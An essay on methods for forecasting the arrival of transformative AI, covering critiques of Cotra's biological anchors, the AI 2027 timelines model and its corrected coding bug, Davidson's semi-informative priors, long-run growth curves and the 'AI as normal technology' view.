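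Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The defence has some merit because training one huge model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when someone can afford it is a rough upper limit. But Cotra didn't treat the forecasting model's dates as upper limits. She wrote in 2022 that its probabilities had been close to her overall view in 2020, and she had also argued that it probably gave early dates too much probability because it left out obstacles such as regulation.

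Nostalgebraist's main objection was that the model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. That objection has mattered little, because AI has advanced quickly enough to make chip prices in the distant future less important. The most important criticism turned out to be one Nostalgebraist made in passing, that the algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers.

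Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the most useful technical objection. Cotra had spread out the computation needed over many orders of magnitude but had used single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. Hobbhahn concluded that the model was overconfident. If Cotra had also given these rates a range, the forecast would have given earlier dates more probability, and testing that range would have shown how much the date depended on algorithms. (Hobbhahn also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, with the benefit of two more years of data.)

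Other critics found the anchors themselves absurd. The evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor did as much computation as a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. But according to Alexander, removing every anchor except the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

Alexander also uses METR's time horizons to judge the anchors, and concludes that a horizon of seconds is too short. It is too early to rule that horizon out, because METR and Cotra measure different things. METR's horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can finish, measured by how long they take people, while Cotra's is how long a model must work during training before it gets useful feedback. Developers first train today's models to predict the next word, which gives almost immediate feedback, yet those models can complete tasks that take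 people hours.

A more worrying objection is that a forecaster can choose inputs to fit a date. Kokotajlo recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, forecasters probably start with an intuition about the date and choose inputs to match. Kokotajlo denied this, saying that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Nobody can settle the dispute from the spreadsheet, but forecasters could guard against fitting inputs to a date by fixing each input before they see the result.

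### Chains of steps

Bio Anchors multiplies quantities, while other forecasters list the steps that must happen, estimate the chance of each one given the earlier steps, and multiply those probabilities. This second method can easily give an answer that is too low. If each of eight steps has a 95% chance, the chance that all eight happen is 66%. If a cautious forecaster says 80% for each, the answer drops to 17%. An 80% estimate sounds confident, so the forecaster may not notice how much doubt has built up over the eight steps.

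Forecasters also tend to forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but the second has a 90% chance once the first has happened. The chance of both is 45%, but someone who multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%. A chain also leaves out every route that skips one of its steps, which is why Yudkowsky objected to relying on scaling alone.

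Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, multiplied six conditional probabilities in 2021 to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070. The probabilities ranged from 40% to 95%, and their product was about 5%. Small changes in each step compound, so adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the result to 12%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

A story told as a chain of events can have the opposite effect. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of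 them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. A detailed AI scenario could persuade readers in the same way, even if its authors present it as only one possibility.

Forecasters can guard against both errors by also estimating the final outcome directly. If the chain gives 5% and the direct estimate is 30%, they should look for missing routes and for steps given too low a probability before trusting either number.

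### Was the decomposition worth it?

If AGI arrives in the 2030s, Cotra's forecast will have been more accurate than the main alternatives that relied on judgment. Metaculus's forecasters in 2020 and the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 both gave later dates. The forecasts used different definitions, but dividing the problem into parts seems to have improved Cotra's forecast. It worked best for parts with long records to extend, such as chip prices.

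Breaking the forecast into parts also meant that Crox could correct it by replacing individual inputs with measurements, which nobody can do with a survey respondent's guess of 2060. The AI Futures Project kept this part of the approach. Lifland and colleagues still estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, but they base the estimate on measured abilities rather than comparisons with brains.

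But the number of parts made the weakest one easy to overlook. The report had more than 200 pages, six anchors and a spreadsheet, so a reader could reasonably assume that someone had studied every input carefully. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky warned that the many assumptions were a reason to doubt the method's reliability, but he didn't identify which one to check. Cotra could have found out by setting each input to its highest and lowest plausible values and seeing how far the date moved. Algorithmic progress, the part she had researched least, would have stood out if her range had gone well above the AlexNet rate.

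## Was the AI 2027 model too complex?

Parts of the AI 2027 forecasting model were too complex. It had about 14 inputs by one count, but two guesses about a single curve strongly influenced its forecast date. Its developers also missed a coding error that changed the date by nine months, which a reader found by running the model backwards. In August 2026, the same team published a model with three inputs that gives similar results to its current full model. Some of the complexity was useful, though. Including the feedback from AI speeding up AI research moved the date by years, and simple trend extrapolations leave that feedback out.

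### How the April 2025 model worked

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, which in the AI 2027 story arrives in March 2027. Their first method extends METR's time-horizon trend:

1. Start from the 80% time horizon of the best public model in March 2025, which was 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years.
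3. Choose how long the horizon currently takes to double. Both used 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.
4. Choose a curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.
5. Add about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models internally than they have released.
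6. Shorten the result to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but he raised the requirement to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed weren't the best in the world. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with the date when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. It then adds time for each ability that AI would still lack. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own estimates. The table gives the medians in months, at 2024's rate of progress.

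| What AI would still have to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

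A simulation turns these guesses into a probability distribution. Each run draws values for most inputs from the forecaster's ranges and keeps a few fixed, such as the 15-minute starting horizon. It then moves forward one day at a time, with research going a little faster as AI improves, until AI has closed all the gaps. The median is the middle arrival date across thousands of runs. With Lifland's inputs, it was August 2027 for the first method and December 2028 for the second. Jurkovic got 2027 from both, and FutureSearch got 2032 from the second.

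### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

The superexponential option in step 4 has an odd property. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. The total time for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Allowing for AI speeding up research makes this date earlier.

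On the superexponential curve, the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs has little effect on the forecast date. Lifland's requirement was about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but AI reaches it only about eight months later. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, the gap would be about 28 months.

The two numbers that matter are the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction in each later doubling time. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45. At 15%, it would be 30 months. Yet the April version fixed the reduction at 10% in every superexponential run.

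### titotal's critique

The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal pointed out that the curve would become infinite on the same date even if AI could currently manage only a nanosecond of work. A Reddit user had similarly changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

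The AI Futures Project's December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* has a reasonable answer to this. The speed of each doubling is supposed to depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under the 10% rule, AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling. But this argument doesn't justify the 10% figure, which nobody had measured.

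The project gives two arguments for superexponential growth. The first is that an AI able to do anything human experts can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon by definition. A horizon that keeps doubling at a fixed pace never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. This seems right, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up starts. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, which the project considers possible but unlikely.

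The second argument is that long tasks depend mostly on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that has those skills for one-year tasks may need little more for two-year tasks. titotal doubted this because the internet has far more examples and tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur can get through a week-long job by copying examples but needs experience for a year-long one.

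Lifland later tested his intuition by estimating how much easier doublings get, without looking at what his answers meant for the model. His estimates implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. By these estimates, the formula made doublings get easier too quickly for short tasks and too slowly for long ones, though Lifland didn't consider this strong evidence. He now thinks he should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

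titotal's second objection was that the data couldn't support so elaborate a model. METR had 11 data points. titotal fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the past almost perfectly. By 2030 one gave a horizon of a few months and the other had already reached infinity. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them.

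| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace since 2024 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

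The first two have already failed. They required an 80% horizon of at least a month and a half of work by mid-2026, but METR measured Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3.1 hours that May.

Without the allowance for faster research, it is much harder to choose between the model's two main curves. Starting from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025, a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 2.2 hours by May 2026, and the superexponential curve gives 2.9. The measured horizon was slightly above both. For December 2026, the constant doubling time gives about 6 hours and the superexponential curve about 16, and in October Todd thought the horizon was on track for six. The superexponential curve becomes infinite in another two years, but almost two years of new data have not settled which curve is better.

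### Differences between the text and the code

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would match the best experts. titotal found that the simulation didn't use this calculation. The forecasters had entered their own date ranges instead. They had published those ranges and explained why they departed from the fit, but many readers would have assumed that the result depended on the fitted curve.

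The fit also depended on Lifland and Jurkovic's guess that the highest possible score was about 2.0, well above the 1.5 they expected from the best human. When titotal estimated this ceiling from the data instead, it was so low that AI had already almost reached it. The AI Futures Project defends setting the ceiling by judgment on the grounds that METR had estimated that much higher scores were possible. That is reasonable, but it means the data influenced the fit less than the graph suggested.

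Another problem was a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed time horizons rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Alexander later posted versions of it with new AI systems added. The graph's caption said each doubling got 15% easier, while the forecasting model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve didn't come from the model and was only meant to give a rough idea of it.

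The most serious problem was a bug that made the simulated research go much too fast. Lifland estimated that AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. He wanted the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus one, to grow by a constant factor from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code didn't subtract the one and got 3.06.

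titotal noticed the symptom by running the model backwards. It gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down, and this contradicted the forecasters' own estimates.

### Corrections

The AI Futures Project admitted "a few outright errors" and paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another critic. Fixing the bug alone pushed back the time-horizon method's median by nine months. All the fixes and improvements together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

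The largest change came from one of Johnson's suggestions. The original model hadn't properly allowed for research getting harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Correcting this in May 2025 moved the time-horizon median by 13 months, more than the bug did. The error was in the model's structure, so a careful check of the code against the text would not have found it.

The project disagreed with titotal about what the errors meant. It considers such corrections normal in a young field and gives the example of Davidson's takeoff model, where better inputs moved the date by about ten years. It also thinks 30% by the end of 2027 was still high enough to take seriously. Both points are fair, but a forecast that moved by more than two years within months of publication was much less certain than "August 2027" suggests. The simulation's 80% range ran from October 2025 to 2039, and readers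 would have done better to remember that range than the median.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions based on a "shoddy toy model". A physicist would want a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good record against data before relying on it, and titotal thought this one had neither. The climate models that Green and Armstrong audited did have a tested mechanism, so this isn't an impossible standard for a forecast. titotal offered no alternative dates and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

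The project answered that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. That person has to rely on some view of timelines, because ignoring AGI means assuming it is far away and avoiding long commitments means assuming it may be close. Making that view explicit makes it easier to question.

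This is a good argument for building and publishing a model. It doesn't show that the model should have 14 inputs, because the alternative could be a simple model. It also doesn't show that modelling improved the forecasts, and the evidence on that is mixed.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, well before the model existed. The model therefore didn't produce the story's date, but it did influence both forecasters. Lifland moved from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions gave earlier dates than he expected. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 two months later, mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. Working through the same model narrowed the gap between their forecasts from eight years to four, though it isn't yet known whether the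 new forecasts are more accurate.

### The three-input model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published what it considers the best simple model for predicting when an automated coder will arrive. The model, which is the uplift extrapolation that gave Kokotajlo's date of May 2028, assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI isn't helping, so going from 1.1 to 1.2 doubles AI's contribution.

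If uplift is u today, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and the gain doubles every D months, then:

months remaining = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

With Kokotajlo's medians (u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5), this gives about 21 months. The table shows what happens when one input changes.

| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2, not 2 | 33 | May 2029 |
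| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 | November 2027 |

The 1.2 is the top of the range that METR found in a study of developers, though METR thinks that range is too low. Anyone can check these dates with a calculator and see which input to argue about. Green and Armstrong count a forecast as simple if its users can understand how it works, and this model easily passes that test. The April 2025 model failed it even with its own developers, who hadn't noticed that their code did something they didn't intend.

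The simple model also has a better target, because its forecast depends less on exactly where the target is set. Lifland's range for the required time horizon, one month to 1,200 years, covers almost 14 doublings, or more than five years at 4.5 months per doubling. In the simple model, doubling the uplift needed for an automated coder adds only about five months to the forecast. But nobody can measure current uplift as precisely as METR can measure performance on a set of tasks.

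Unlike the full model, the simple model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement and the possibility that growth in computing power slows. The two models still give similar dates because these effects push in opposite directions and, in the full model, the gain grows almost exponentially until an automated coder is close.

### How reality compared with the story

AI 2027 made dated predictions, so its pace can be compared with actual progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised the estimate to 75% in July, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

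The average hides large differences:

- The story had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than companies reached it in the story.
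- The prediction for how much the public would care about AI was the furthest off.
- By August 2026, the Chinese government did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects, as the story had it doing by the middle of the year.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% by averaging over individual predictions. They preferred the lower figures, which is to their credit because they were assessing their own work.

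The accuracy of AI 2027's time-horizon forecast depends on which curve is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the website. People who judged AI 2027 by the website's graph would have concluded that its forecast was much too fast, even though the model run was close to the actual trend.

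The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its authors expected progress to be, so progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace doesn't mean their forecasts were too early. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians for a superhuman coder were later (2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland). In January 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds.

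In the story, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At a constant pace, Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 implied progress at about 59% of the story's speed, and Lifland's median of mid-2030 implied about 37%. Progress at 65% to 75% was therefore a little faster than Kokotajlo's median implied and much faster than Lifland's. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress about 1.7-fold. On that one measure, reality was five months ahead of the story.

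### What open code achieved

Very little evidence supports the checklist's guideline on full disclosure, so AI 2027 is a useful case. The simulation was only about 300 lines long, and the write-up contained almost no equations. An outsider could not have found the multiplier bug from the text alone, because the text described what Lifland meant the code to do. With access to the code, titotal found the bug's symptom within about two months, working in spare time.

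The website's graph makes a good comparison, because the code that drew it wasn't in the published files. That code also had a bug, which applied the 15% speed-up to each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon. This bent the curve far more sharply. titotal could see that the graph didn't match the model but not why, and the project found the cause itself well after the critique. This is only one case, but the error in the open code was found sooner.

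Outsiders can find an error long before most readers hear about it. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. In December 2025, eight months after publication, the project added a note about the bug and a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Most early visitors probably never saw either. Running the model backwards before publication would have taken little effort, and the project admits that this would have caught the bug.

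Publishing also helped correct a mistake by the critic titotal, who first said the write-up left out the RE-Bench date ranges, then found them in a table and apologised.

### Lifland's adjustments

In April 2025 Lifland forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, later than either of his model's medians, August 2027 and December 2028. He chose a later date because the model might be flawed or missing something, and because other methods seemed to point later. Jurkovic and FutureSearch also moved their dates later, by about a year each. FutureSearch liked the benchmarks-and-gaps method, but *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* warns that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

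The adjustment looked wise for a while, because the corrected time-horizon method gave November 2029, close to Lifland's 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment and that 2030 now seemed more accurate than December 2028.

Less than three months later, Lifland and all his co-authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than a superhuman coder, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, December 2028 was already too late, and the adjustment made the forecast worse. But both verdicts compare an old forecast with Lifland's newest opinion rather than with an outcome, so we can't tell from either whether the adjustment was good.

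Lifland published his reasons, so we can still examine them. Giving reasons is also what helped in Goodwin's experiment on sales forecasts. However, the possibility that the model contains mistakes is more a reason to widen the range than to move the date later, since mistakes can go in either direction. Lifland argued for a later date because the factors he hadn't modelled seemed more likely to cause delays, but he had no calculation behind the size of the adjustment.

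An allowance for unknown mistakes should also shrink when people find the mistakes. In July 2025, after the corrections, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of new evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. But the corrections had moved the model's forecast by a similar amount, so he seems to have kept most of the original allowance on top of them. He could argue that a model with several known errors probably has more. By August 2026 he was making a smaller adjustment, because the team had tested its new model more thoroughly.

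### What did the complexity add?

The feedback from AI speeding up research was worth including. When titotal ran the benchmarks-and-gaps method with Lifland's inputs, removing this feedback moved the median four years later. A forecaster who leaves it out and extends a simple trend is still assuming that AI won't speed up research more than it already does.

The modelers also repeatedly misjudged the feedback. The bug made it too strong. The AI Futures Project's replacement model of December 2025 assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation, a major reason its date for automated coding was three to five years later. If METR's recent estimates are right, those speed-ups were too small. The original model, even with the bug, may turn out to have had the more accurate date, but only by luck.

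The list of gaps was useful because it showed where the forecasters disagreed, which they could not have learned by exchanging dates alone. FutureSearch's gaps add up to about 75 months, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic, and much of the difference comes from two rows, working without clear feedback and "anything else". The RE-Bench step was much less useful. Its fitted curve never entered the simulation, and the project agrees that it combined that step badly with the time-horizon step.

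A complex model is also harder to repair when it fails. In August 2026, even the version with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. When METR's estimates implied that it was, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched. Those runs gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while their simple extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. The complexity helped here, because a single trend line can't be filtered like this. But the date came from runs that were very unlikely under the model, and they couldn't tell which of its assumptions were wrong.

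Lifland's May 2025 update listed seven changes and how far each one moved the median, which suggests a way to decide which parts to keep. In the time-horizon method, one change moved the median by 13 months, two by three to five months, and four by a month or less. Unless those four noticeably changed the range of dates, Lifland could have left them out, and there would have been less code that could contain a bug.

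## What past cases can guide forecasts of an unprecedented technology?

Forecasters who check how similar cases turned out tend to be more accurate than those who consider only the case at hand. But the evidence for this comes from things that happen often, such as software projects and labour disputes, and no one has built AGI. Forecasters have compared it with ambitious research goals, the Industrial Revolution and electricity. Their answers depend mostly on which comparison they choose.

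### Structured analogies and reference classes

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped design a course on decision making for Israeli high schools. Team members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

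The experienced member was using reference-class forecasting. In this method, the forecaster picks a set of similar past cases, uses the spread of their outcomes as a starting estimate, and only then adjusts for what is special about the new case.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell this story and suggest a stricter procedure. They suspected that people who think of analogies on their own stop at the first one that supports their forecast. Their procedure has five steps:

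1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible.
4. Each expert rates how similar each case is, from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule, such as taking the outcome of the case that each expert rated most similar.

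Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Experts using their own judgment picked the right outcome 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and 60% when they had thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Green and Armstrong did not select the experts or assign them to methods at random.

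The 57% average error reduction in the Golden Rule checklist comes from this conflict research, the study of two software projects, and a study in which a group worked out its analogies together. The average is 57% if the conflict research contributes 39%. The 39% reduction is for experts who thought of at least two cases, compared with random guessing. Compared with experts' ordinary judgment, structured analogies reduced error on the conflicts by only 21%. None of the three studies tested forecasts of the arrival of a new general technology.

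*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes results from the tournament team that identified the superforecasters. Its trained forecasters recorded which principles from their training they used, and only the use of reference classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Kokotajlo noted, though, that the tournament's questions were short-range, so these results don't directly show whether reference classes help with long-range questions about AI.

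### Laplace's rule

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt to forecast AGI from past cases. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much work goes into AI each year and that AGI hasn't arrived. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

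Davidson starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose every trial has the same chance of success, and at first all values of that chance between 0 and 1 seem equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is:

1 / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary trials to the real ones, one a success and one a failure. If each of the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed trial, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year, or about 1.5%. The chance of 16 more years without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

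The rule starts from an absurd position. With n at zero, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with a larger number, N, so that the chance in the first year is 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

If N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

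Davidson's most useful finding from this formula is that decades of failure are only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. With N at 300, the yearly chance falls from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364 after 64 failures. The failures since 1956 can't justify giving AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036. Someone who gave it so low a chance would have to believe that, before anyone started, AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

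### Where does the starting chance come from?

Davidson used four reference classes to choose N. The third column in the table applies the formula to each one.

| Past cases | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Relevance, according to Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 | 0.5% to 12% | Highest |
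| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1 in 100 | At most 9% | Weak |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 8% | Moderate |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% | Lowest |

Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data, but Davidson considered them the least like AGI. The most relevant class is based on 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Those 11 exclude the fields that failed, and Davidson could adjust for this only by judgment.

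Davidson acknowledges that all four arguments are "fairly weak". He chose these classes because he could derive a number from them, not because they were the most relevant. He settled on 1 in 300 and considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable.

### What counts as a trial?

Dividing time more finely barely changes the 20% from Laplace's rule. Using months instead of years as trials, for example, multiplies both the past failures and the future attempts by 12. Whether trials are defined by time or by something else matters much more.

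If research effort drives progress, a trial could be a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. A faster-growing field then has more trials a year. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, and this roughly doubled the forecast. A trial could also be a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run.

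The start date matters too. Someone might argue that no attempt before about 2000 had a real chance, because computation comparable to a human brain's was unaffordable. The earlier failures would then be no reason to lower a forecast. The table gives Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
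| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson set the weights by intuition, giving 30% to each kind of trial and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

Part of the computation estimate is already out of date. Davidson gave slightly more than half the weight to a scenario in which the largest training run of 2036 costs only $100 million. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

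A bigger weakness, which Davidson acknowledged, is that the method ignores how close AI is to AGI. If the person in isolation repeated the calendar-year calculation at the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 4.2% to 2.6%, because six more years had passed without AGI. The calculation would not account for AI's progress in those years from GPT-3 to solving a Millennium Prize problem.

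Comparing Davidson's two forecasts shows how much this information matters. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, puts the chance of AGI at 10% by about 2044 and at 50% only after 2100. Davidson's takeoff model, which uses trends in computation and algorithms, originally had a median in the early 2040s. The reference classes are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but everyone forecasting AI today knows more than that.

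### Very long-run growth

Other forecasters look for a pattern in all of economic history. The economist Robin Hanson divides it into periods of steady growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years when they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. Another transition of similar size would make the economy double every few weeks or months.

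Hanson also counted the doublings in each period. There were about nine in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and, by 2008, ten in the industrial era, which suggests that the next transition is due. But the reference class has only two members, and the argument includes no reason why a period should end after a certain number of doublings.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. In his 2020 model, the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Like AI 2027's superexponential curve, Roodman's reaches infinity on a finite date, for which his median estimate was 2047. He took this as a sign that the long-run trend is unstable and that growth could become explosive, not as a forecast of infinite output.

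A similar forecast has just failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population that day was about 8.3 billion. The curve had fitted the past well, but population growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed as people chose to have fewer children.

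This failure suggests how to judge Roodman's curve. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. This loop broke when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. World output has also grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the decades before. Supporters of the growth argument reply that AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more AI systems to do research even if it doesn't raise more human researchers. They may be right, but their argument depends on what AI can do, and the historical curve adds little support for it.

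### Electricity and computers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from a different set of cases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". By calling AI normal, they mean that it isn't like a separate species that acts on its own. In slides based on the same work, Narayanan puts the timing of AI's transformative effects at "over decades".

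They argue that after AI gains an ability, companies still have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before the economy changes. Computers, like electricity in American factories, were slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

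Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified what the comparison covers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they objected to readers moving toward their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5. Their argument concerns how fast society changes, so one product shouldn't affect it much. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to separate the economic argument from the one about misuse, because a company has to reorganise before it benefits from AI and an attacker doesn't.

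They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that growth and employment have so far looked as they would with a normal technology. But he rejects the comparison for AI's dangers, because AI develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee.

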